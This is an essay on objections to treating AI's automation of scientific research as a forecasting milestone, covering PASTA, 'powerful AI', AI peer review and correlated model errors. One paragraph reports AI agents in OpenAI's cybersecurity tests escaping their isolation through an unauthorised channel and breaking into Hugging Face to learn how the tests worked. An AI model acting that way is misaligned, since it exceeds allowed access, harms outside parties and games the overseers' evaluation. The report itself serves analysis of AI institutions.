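# Objections to Automating Science as an AI Milestone

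## What the milestone claims and how it can be criticised

A science-automation milestone is a stated level of AI ability to do scientific research that forecasters use as a marker. They usually want to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change human life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they need a recognisable event to put a date on. Many choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. Others choose the point at which AI can take over research, because they expect research to lead to new technology, and new technology to large changes in the way people live.

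Some critics argue that science is a collective practice made up of very different fields and tasks, so no single level of ability could amount to automating it. Others argue that experiments, regulatory approval and the slow spread of inventions limit progress more than a shortage of ideas does, or that publishing more papers doesn't prove that knowledge is growing. How strong these objections are depends on how a forecaster defines the milestone, and the definitions vary considerably.

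### Three wordings

The broadest wording comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), he proposed the name PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that can take over essentially everything people now have to do to speed up science and technology. PASTA may be one system or, as Karnofsky leans towards thinking, a collection. Developers might train some systems to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge whether a paper is original and free of errors, and others to manage the rest. He does not expect a single deliberate project to produce PASTA. Many separate products could improve until some set of them can do everything in science and technology that used to need a person, in which case PASTA might have no clear launch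 date. He thought it more likely than not that someone would develop it this century.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, described a level of ability that he calls "powerful AI". He runs the AI company Anthropic and dislikes the term AGI. Powerful AI has six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, to the point of proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch.
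- It has every interface open to a person working remotely, from text and video to a keyboard and the internet, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developers can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may respond more slowly.
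- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one, as people do.

Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the definition and said that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that it might totally fail. Both milestones concern research on AI rather than science at large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company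 wrote that, by its own measurements, it had reached that goal. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system.

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, describe the automated AI researcher more loosely, as a system that can accelerate and increasingly automate the research process while it remains steerable and accountable. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) They believe that by March 2028, AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff may do "a significant fraction" of the company's research. The September post instead refers to creating the automated researcher by that date. These may not be the same achievement, since a company could hand a large share of its work to machines that still needed a person at every important step.

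### Why forecasters watch research

The case for watching research starts from the fact that only so many people are in a position to have new ideas, and the population grows slowly. Computers already play a part in innovation, as Karnofsky observes, but they cannot do everything that having new ideas requires. Human minds therefore remain the bottleneck, limiting the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become.

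AI could ease that shortage because software is easy to copy. A new scientist takes decades to raise and educate, while a trained model can run on as many machines as its owner can afford. A million copies working at ten times human speed, which is at or below the bottom of the range in Amodei's definition, would put in as many hours of thinking as ten million people. Much of the dispute over the milestone is about whether ten million extra thinkers would make science go ten times faster, or twice as fast.

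Karnofsky adds a feedback loop. If the systems were at least as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more such systems, their ideas would increase the number of researchers, who would then produce more ideas. He thinks this could produce explosive progress even if the systems never became much cleverer than the people they replaced. OpenAI's milestones focus on this loop, since they cover research on AI. Altman and Pachocki expect that within the next few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. Amodei thinks the loop has already started at Anthropic, where AI writes much of the code, and that it may be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own.

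The choice also has a practical appeal. Karnofsky introduced PASTA partly to avoid what he regards as the unnecessary baggage of debates about AGI. He thinks something narrower than general intelligence would be enough to make this the most important century in history. A forecaster who adopts PASTA can ask whether machines can do scientific work without having to settle whether they think as people do.

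### From a capable machine to a cured patient

People care about the milestone because they expect cures, cheaper energy and higher incomes to follow. That expectation relies on AI ability leading to research output, that output becoming accepted and usable knowledge, and that knowledge affecting health or the economy. Research output here means the countable products of research, such as papers, proofs, hypotheses and candidate molecules. Scientific progress means growth in knowledge that people have established, can use or can understand.

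Suppose a drug company asks an AI system for a molecule that will block a protein involved in some cancer. This can fail at the first step if the system lacks the ability to find one. Perhaps the system did well on published test problems because their proteins resembled those in its training data, but it does no better than a routine computer search on this protein.

Even if the ability is real, the system may produce no usable output. Perhaps nobody has measured the protein well enough for any designer, human or artificial, to work from, or perhaps the system returns thousands of structures that no chemist can make.

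Now let the company have a molecule that its chemists can make. What it holds is research output, a proposal that the molecule will work. To turn the proposal into knowledge somebody has to test it, first in cells and animals and then in patients. Amodei notes that animal experiments can take months or more and that human ones often take years. The molecule may poison the liver, or shrink tumours in mice and do nothing for people, or succeed in one laboratory and fail in the next. (A well-run trial that ends in failure also teaches something, though not what the company hoped to learn.)

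A drug that passes its trials can still do little for health, either because it costs more than hospitals will pay or because its effect is weak. According to Amodei, the average cancer drug today extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects. He is still fairly relaxed about deployment in medicine because he thinks that drugs, once developed, generally come into use, which he would not say of nuclear power or supersonic flight.

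All three wordings of the milestone describe the beginning of this chain, but the benefits people hope for come only at the end. A forecaster who infers from "AI can do research" that "disease will decline" is making a claim about every link, including those in which AI may have no part.

### Ill-defined or misleading

Critics of the milestone tend to conflate the complaint that it is ill-defined with the weaker complaint that it is hard to measure. If the milestone is ill-defined, there is no fact about when AI reaches it. Two people could agree on everything the machines can and cannot do, yet disagree about whether science is now automated, and no further evidence would settle the matter. Better tests might settle it if the milestone were only hard to measure.

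OpenAI's research intern is a concrete example of the complaint. The definition gives a length of task, up to a few days of a skilled researcher's time, but no success rate. It allows for help, with the phrase "under human direction", but doesn't specify how much. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. In a November sequel with the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks of many steps, succeeded on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Readers who accept all these figures can still disagree about whether OpenAI announced its milestone too early. Those who think an intern should finish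 most assignments without help will say it did, while those who remember that human interns need help too may be satisfied.

Calling the milestone misleading means claiming that AI can reach it without bringing about what people infer from it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes a precedent, the popular form of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. People had talked about that milestone for decades, and it had seemed impossibly far off. According to OpenAI, machines then passed it, some good new products came out of the technology, and "not much about the world changed". The complaint in such a case is about what people had expected to follow from passing the test, so it would stand even if everyone agreed on when a machine first passed.

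It is hard to bring both complaints against the same wording, because a critic can't show that AI reached a milestone and that little came of it without being able to tell that AI reached it. In practice, the complaints often apply to different wordings. PASTA covers, by definition, every human activity needed to speed up science, so having PASTA without faster science would be close to a contradiction, unless something other than human activity were setting the pace. The bigger problem with PASTA is knowing which activities belong on the list and, before science speeds up, whether machines can really do them all. The research intern is closer to something a company can test in-house, but much less follows from it, and a newspaper reader who hears that AI can now do research may infer much more than OpenAI claimed.

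### Capabilities and outcomes

Each of these complaints can be made about a capability milestone, which measures what AI systems can do, or an outcome milestone, which measures what happens in the world, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of progress. Amodei separates the two more carefully than most writers. He treats powerful AI as a capability, and the outcome he forecasts is that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine will advance as far as human scientists alone would have taken them in 50 to 100 years.

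He argues for the step from one to the other. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. His favourite example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind it, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. He also lists factors that limit what intelligence can do, including the fixed speed of experiments, and he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year. Somebody might accept that powerful AI will exist by 2028 but reject all his claims about the following decade.

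Some of the numbers that companies publish measure activity rather than capability or outcomes. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company points out that its computing power had also grown over that period, and it expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

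An outcome milestone is less open to the charge of being misleading, because it names what people care about. But nobody can observe a tenfold acceleration until it is well under way, and by then a forecast of it has lost most of its value as a warning. An outcome milestone can be ill-defined too, because measuring the acceleration requires an agreed unit of scientific progress and an estimate of what scientists would have achieved without AI. A capability is easier to test in advance, which is a good reason to forecast a date for the capability instead, but the forecaster must then argue separately that it would lead to the acceleration.

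## Science as a collective process of criticism and agreement

PASTA, powerful AI and the automated researcher all treat research as work that machines could take over from people. Many philosophers and sociologists of science think this leaves something out. In their view, a scientist who finds something has so far only made a claim, which becomes scientific knowledge once other scientists have criticised it and come to accept it. Some critics conclude that AI cannot automate science, however able it becomes. Their argument, reduced to its steps, is this:

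1. A claim becomes scientific knowledge only when a community has criticised and accepted it.
2. A community's acceptance is not an ability that any one agent can have.
3. So no AI system can automate science.

Better test scores are no answer to this argument, because it does not depend on how capable AI systems are.

### Five accounts of the scientific community

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave an early account of science as a social institution in a 1942 essay now known as "The Normative Structure of Science". He described four norms. Scientists should judge claims without regard to who made them, treat findings as common property, keep personal interests out of their results, and withhold belief until they have examined the evidence. He called the last of these organised scepticism. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud to scientists' work being open to checking by fellow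 experts, rather than to scientists being unusually honest. On this view, reliability comes more from the arrangement between scientists than from any one of them.

In "The Republic of Science" (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi compared science to a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in full view of one another. Each person chooses the next move by watching which pieces the others have fitted, and nobody could direct the whole effort from above. Polanyi also pointed out that no scientist can judge more than a small part of science. But each can judge the neighbouring specialities, whose members can judge their own neighbours, so common standards reach across fields that have no expert in common. On this account, scientific opinion is divided among thousands of people, and none of them holds all of it.

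Thomas Kuhn went furthest towards making agreement the test. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of model achievements that teaches them which problems are worth solving and what a good solution looks like. When two paradigms compete, each side weighs the evidence partly by its own standards, so Kuhn held that there is no higher standard than the assent of the relevant community. The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that this made scientific change a matter of mob psychology. Kuhn replied that scientists on both sides still value accuracy, consistency and simplicity, even when they apply those values differently.

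Helen Longino held that acceptance of a claim is worth little without the right kind of criticism. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption tend not to notice it, so they need critics who don't share it. In her sense of knowledge, a community produces it to the extent that the community has recognised places for criticism, changes its beliefs in response, shares some public standards, and spreads intellectual authority evenly enough that nobody wins an argument by rank.

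Philip Kitcher's paper "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) adds that a scientific community can be more efficient when some members pursue an approach that all of them think less promising. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and have two methods. If all of them use the better method, they have a 60% chance of success. If only eighty use it, the chance drops to just 58%, because the last twenty were mostly duplicating work. The other twenty have a 20% chance with the worse method. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.42 × 0.80, or about 66%. Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this division of labor, since a chemist who wants credit has fewer rivals on the neglected method.

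Merton, Polanyi, Longino and Kitcher mostly describe jobs that a scientific community does, such as catching fraud, coordinating work, exposing hidden assumptions and dividing researchers among competing approaches. If the community matters because of these jobs, one can ask whether something else could do them.

### The argument applied to AI

In *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?*, the University at Albany philosopher Buccella (2026) applies this tradition to AI. She thinks AI is far from automating science and may never do so. She describes scientists as creating knowledge through skilled practice, debate and agreed standards that social and political values help shape. In her view, science has authority because it rests on goals, experiences and aspirations that people share. She believes a project to replace scientists would turn science into a caricature of itself.

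Buccella also argues that AI models get information about the world only through data that people have prepared. Her example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures and was trained on structures scientists had already worked out. Its developers won a Nobel Prize in chemistry in 2024. This is a separate argument about the source of a system's knowledge, and it might not apply to a machine that ran its own experiments, although such a machine would still have no human community behind its results.

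In *Automating science*, Hinsen (2026) describes science as a collective process for accumulating reliable knowledge, though he admits that any definition this short is a caricature. Some of that knowledge exists only in practitioners. Nobody learns chemistry from books alone, and if every chemist died, he writes, the books would become unintelligible. Researchers also depend on fields they cannot judge, as when a biologist uses statistical methods, so they have to trust other people's judgment about what is reliable.

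Hinsen then imagines a network of computers and robots that does all of science and answers any question put to it, and asks which expert or institution could certify it. The engineers who built it could inspect it at first. But if it does all future science, no human scientists will be left after a few decades, and later generations will have nobody to ask. Hinsen takes some comfort in believing that nobody proposes automation this extreme. Karnofsky's PASTA comes close, though it is a forecast and not a proposal. Hinsen asks anyone who discusses automating science to say where the machine's part ends and the human part begins, which few definitions of the milestone do.

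*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) makes the more modest claim that social and institutional factors are often the main constraints on what AI can do for science. Laboratories keep data in incompatible formats, employers give little credit for building datasets, and machine-learning researchers pursue predictive accuracy when biologists want to know why a protein is stable. Channing and Ghosh call the autonomous "AI scientist" a myth, partly because headlines about it credit the algorithm for the work of the people who curated the data and ran the experiments.

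Channing and Ghosh, too, use AlphaFold as an example. For years before it appeared, research groups had tested their methods against one another in CASP, a recurring assessment of protein-structure prediction. Channing and Ghosh regard that shared, consistently scored problem as the critical contribution. CASP shows that a community's work contributed to one famous AI success, but not that every later success will need such a community. Obstacles like incompatible data slow research down without making its automation impossible. Channing and Ghosh also say that current systems can search within problems but cannot formulate them. This is a claim about ability, which newer systems could overturn.

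### From one machine to many

The argument concludes that no AI system can do science because no single agent can supply a community's acceptance. This inference fails if an AI system can contain many agents, and Karnofsky's PASTA and Amodei's powerful AI could both consist of many systems working together. No individual human can supply a community's acceptance either, yet nobody concludes that humans cannot do science. The argument needs a further premise, that at least some members of the community must be people.

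Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, describe how a machine research group might work. One agent proposes a model, another looks for inconsistencies and signs of overfitting, a third tests the predictions against data, and a fourth coordinates the rest. The researchers report that in one controlled demonstration Denario, a prototype some of them built, identified on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of modified gravity free of "ghosts", unphysical solutions that make a theory unstable. One demonstration, reported by a team that includes the system's developers, is little evidence of how often the critic catches the proposer's mistakes. Jimenez and colleagues expect people to keep framing the questions and deciding which results matter.

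A scientific community does two things with a claim, and they are easily confused. It looks for errors, which can be called functional criticism, and for this purpose it doesn't matter who finds them. It also gives the claim social standing, which means that other people may rely on it, someone is accountable if it is wrong, and the question counts as settled. A machine could be excellent at finding errors and still lack the standing to settle a question.

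The ability to cooperate does not guarantee good criticism either. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with an incident of July 2026 involving about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. Around 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information about how the tests worked. Polanyi might have recognised the mutual adjustment among the agents, but the group had adopted a shared aim outside its assigned tasks and made considerable progress towards it before anyone stopped it.

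### A conference with machine authors and reviewers

In October 2025 a group of researchers, most of them at Stanford University, held an online conference called Agents4Science, with AI systems as the main authors and the first reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Every paper had to have an AI system as first author, and people could be co-authors. Of 315 submissions, the organisers rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions.

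The AI reviewers caught some real mistakes. All three noticed that a paper's abstract did not match its contents, and one found a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Their quality scores were less consistent. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini's 4.23. On the papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5 differed from the expert by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones.

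The organisers also ran an automatic check that searched the web for every reference. It found nothing suspicious in 111 papers, or 44%, and flagged at least one possibly invented reference in each of the others. Papers whose authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Only about seven accepted papers were in this group, so the drop is weak evidence that human help improved the work.

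The conference only partly tested functional criticism, because the experts read only papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so nobody knows how many good papers were rejected. It hardly tested social standing, because people made the final decisions. The organisers did publish all the submissions and reviews. On the Agents4Science website, they told prospective authors to expect errors that the AI reviewers would miss, and invited the wider community to point them out.

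Later AI reviewers did better in a more careful comparison. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' referees and others from AI. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human referee of each paper. Fewer of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct (86.2% compared with 92.3%), but the correct ones tended to matter more. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it was told to raise at most five points, while the referees also listed minor ones. Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that only people can produce useful scientific criticism.

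### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

A panel of reviewers catches more errors than a single reviewer only if its members don't all miss the same ones. Suppose that a paper contains a serious error and that a typical reviewer notices such errors 70% of the time. Ten reviewers who judge independently will all miss it with probability 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. If the panel is instead ten identical copies of an AI model that is as good as a typical reviewer, and the copies always reach the same verdict, they will all miss the error 30% of the time, just as one reviewer would.

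In practice, copies of a model vary from run to run. Suppose that 20% of serious errors are in a blind spot shared by all copies, and that each copy independently catches any other error with probability 87.5%. One copy still catches 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%, of all serious errors. But the probability that *n* copies all miss an error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ, which never falls below 20%.

| Number of reviewers | Chance that independent reviewers all miss the error | Chance that copies with a shared blind spot all miss it |
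|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20% |

Adding the second copy provides almost all the benefit of the panel of copies. Human reviewers who went to similar graduate schools and read the same textbooks also share blind spots, so a real human panel falls somewhere between the two columns.

The same thing happens when an editor averages reviewers' scores. If the errors in the scores all have the same variance and any two of them have correlation ρ, then *n* reviewers are equivalent to *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a million to only about 2.

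The scores of the three AI reviewers at Agents4Science had an average correlation of 0.48, but the formula needs the correlation between their mistakes. Good reviewers' scores should agree to some extent because they are responding to the same merits. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores for papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers apparently respond to something in common that people don't, although noise in the human scores would also lower the second correlation.

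Questions with known answers give a more direct measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so progress in AI may not remove the problem.

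Majority voting does not remove errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models answered incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The test used legal questions, not research papers, but it shows that a majority vote can reject a correct answer that some models gave.

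Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in reviews of scientific papers. They paired each point in one review with each point in another review of the same paper. The two points made the same criticism in 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from human referees, even though the AI reviewers used models from three different companies. Some of that difference probably comes from the length of the reviews, because longer lists contain more pairs that cannot match. AI reviewers made about four points each and humans nearly nine. Two identical lists of four points would match in 25% of pairs, compared with 11% for two identical lists of nine. Adjusting for this reduces the gap from sevenfold to roughly threefold.

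Combining human and AI reviewers worked better in the same study. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human referee had made, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing one human referee on a panel with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticism, but three AI reviewers together made fewer than half of the human referees' points.

The design of the reviewing system matters as well as the model inside it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewing systems on astrophysics papers with deliberately inserted errors. Pairs of systems agreed only moderately on which errors they detected, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54, and systems with similar success rates caught visibly different sets of errors.

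Defenders of AI reviewing can fairly reply that human panels are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues accept this but argue that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel when their judgements are combined, while a bias in a widely used model recurs wherever the model is used. Three referees per paper are too few for much of this cancelling to happen. The protection against error comes mostly from the many people who later read the paper, try to use it and fail, and it would weaken if they all relied on the same model to read it for them.

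Independent checks can also catch shared errors without adding more reviewers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, separates checks that a system generates internally, such as one AI model grading another's draft, from checks by something independent of it. Independent checks include laboratory tests and proof assistants, which are programs that verify every step of a formal proof. If a thousand copies of a model agree that a compound kills a bacterium, a test on one dish of bacteria can show that they are all wrong. Such checks do part of the job that Longino gives to critics with different viewpoints. But somebody still has to choose the test and interpret the result, and a shared assumption can bias either step.

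### Rules for a machine community

Törnberg responds to these problems by proposing new institutions for machine science, instead of giving AI the roles of author and referee in existing ones. Under his scheme, an agent's operator would have to earn credits for publishing by providing adequate reviews. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. They would judge whether the evidence supports a claim separately from how much attention the claim deserves. Publication would be provisional, with rewards for replication and for well-founded challenges. Törnberg runs an experimental journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that puts several of these rules into practice, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it.

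A machine community would have one advantage over Kitcher's chemists, who divide themselves between two methods only if their ambitions happen to lead them to. An operator can assign a fifth of the agents to the unpopular method. (Without such instructions, agents built on one model might well crowd onto the same topics.) But an operator cannot assign agents different blind spots, because nobody has a list of the blind spots.

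In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a research system called BLAZE, in which agents with different roles criticise one another and projects with unresolved objections go back for revision. People keep authority over the aims, the experimental risks and the final conclusions. Yao, Xu and colleagues warn that agents which share a model and the same sources can reach a false consensus, and they acknowledge that their completed cases do not establish a general gain in reliability.

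Törnberg thinks AI populations would make good experimental subjects because researchers can run matched groups of agents under different rules and plant known errors for them to find, which no one can do with whole human disciplines. Nobody has yet done this at scale, so the claim that AI communities can criticise themselves well is a reasonable hypothesis with little evidence.

### Trust, accountability and the last word

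If such experiments succeed and a machine community finds errors better than any human one, would its conclusions have the standing of science? Hinsen's worry about certification applies most directly to whether people could trust those conclusions, but he also gives part of an answer. He writes that the best evidence for Newton's mechanics is the huge amount of technology that depends on it. People who have never studied mechanics can see that a bridge stands. The grandchildren in his thought experiment could similarly judge the machine by whether its earlier predictions came true and its designs worked. That record would help much less with a claim about the effects of a diet over fifty years, or about the early universe, where a wrong answer might never cause anyone any trouble.

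Accountability is harder to transfer to AI agents. A scientist who fakes data can lose their career, but if an agent fakes data, its operator can delete it and start another under a new name. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for what their agents publish, much as laboratories already answer for their instruments. However, a person might then have to answer for reasoning that nobody in the laboratory can follow.

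Another objection concerns who has the authority to declare a question settled. Baumann and colleagues point out that peer review helps communities decide where research should go, and they argue that handing it over entirely to AI would be a risky transfer of power even if the AI reviewers were excellent. This is a strong reason for people to keep the final decision, but not a reason to think they couldn't give it up. It therefore supports a policy on AI in science more than it supports the claim that automation is impossible.

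### Must the community be human?

The premise that no single agent can supply a community's acceptance holds, but it rules out only a machine working alone. The premise about criticism and acceptance is disputed because it can mean either that acceptance by people is part of what science is, or that this is how science works now.

Under the stronger meaning, scientific findings would be like court verdicts. A machine that predicted every jury's decision perfectly would still not have convicted anyone, because only a court can convict. Buccella seems to think of science this way when she rests its authority on human life. A temperature reading, by contrast, is right if the thermometer is accurate, whether or not anyone agrees with it.

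Science has something of both. A panel of experts that declares a treatment safe is acting rather like a court. But if machines designed a vaccine and it worked, it would protect people whether or not any immunologist had accepted the explanation. Someone who insists that there is no scientific knowledge here until people accept it can do so consistently. The insistence then settles how to use the word "science", and a forecaster could give up the word and predict the vaccine. (Mathematicians had a related argument in 2026, over results that no person understands.)

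The history of science supports the weaker meaning. Hinsen dates quality control by journals and peer review only to about the 1960s, and Newton's *Principia* became accepted knowledge long before that. Longino's conditions also support it, because they require a community to hear criticism and respond to it, and do not mention biology. Ten copies of one model would fail her test, as would ten like-minded professors, because both groups lack different viewpoints.

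The social-process argument still supports requiring more than one brilliant system in any definition of the milestone. The definition also has to include criticism from sources that don't make the same mistakes, and specify who accepts the results. If PASTA includes judging other people's results and vouching for them, it requires people to trust machines with both tasks. Otherwise, those tasks stay with people, who can only do them at human speed.

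## Whether results without human understanding count as science

Even if machines learned to criticise one another well and people came to trust them, they might still produce results that nobody understands. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) ask the reader to imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains itself. It could provide a vaccine for a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. Heidari and Mohseni think most of us would use its answers, and should. But nobody could say why the vaccine worked, and if the oracle disappeared, nobody could continue its research.

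The understanding objection starts from the claim that science aims at human understanding and not only at true statements. If so, a machine that produces true statements no person understands has automated something other than science. Heidari and Mohseni defend a milder premise, that understanding is one indispensable aim of science among several. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that AI is more accurate and efficient than human researchers, so better models would not answer their objection.

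### Knowing that, knowing why and building on it

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next row is 6 and 6. By experiment he found that repeatedly taking differences of *k*th powers eventually gives a constant, *k*! (1 × 2 × … × *k*). At that point he had good evidence that the rule held, but he didn't know why.

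The reason is that taking differences of a polynomial lowers its degree by one and multiplies its leading coefficient by the old degree. So *n*³ turns into an expression that begins with 3*n*², then one that begins with 6*n*, and then 6. Somebody who knows this can answer questions that the rule about powers does not cover, such as where the process ends for 2*n*³ + 5*n*, which is at 12.

People can also build on a result without knowing why it holds. A child who knows only that the last row of differences is always 6 can work out the next cube by addition: 24 + 6 is 30, 61 + 30 is 91, and 125 + 91 is 216. Much of the disagreement about AI mathematics is over how far people can build on results they don't understand.

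### The medallists' declaration

Mathematics is a good test of the objection because it needs no experiments that could slow progress, and a computer can check a proof that no person follows. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give with a discovery.

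Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems have served as landmarks because a person who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the idea, until a student could learn it from a textbook. When a machine solves a problem, the solution may come without a new idea or the work that makes it teachable. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also signed, said that airdropping someone on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing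 it.

The medallists add that students develop their skills by working on problems, and that ideas from AI will become fully part of mathematics only if willing mathematicians develop them. They fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports over 7,000 signatures after a week. Mathematicians had already issued the Leiden Declaration, which Heidari and Mohseni say also bases its norms for AI in mathematics on the value of understanding. Tao regretted that the medallists, who wanted to act quickly, had not consulted as widely as the Leiden drafters.

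Forecasters who watch for AI to solve a famous problem may be relying on the same proxy. If they take the solution as a sign of deep new insight, they assume that the link between the two, which held for human mathematicians, also holds for machines. The medallists' argument is not an objection if forecasters only want to know whether AI can solve the problem.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, so 722 is not a count of discoveries (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published a result on roughly 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims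 complete solutions for 63% of the families and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed complete solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat that claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves.

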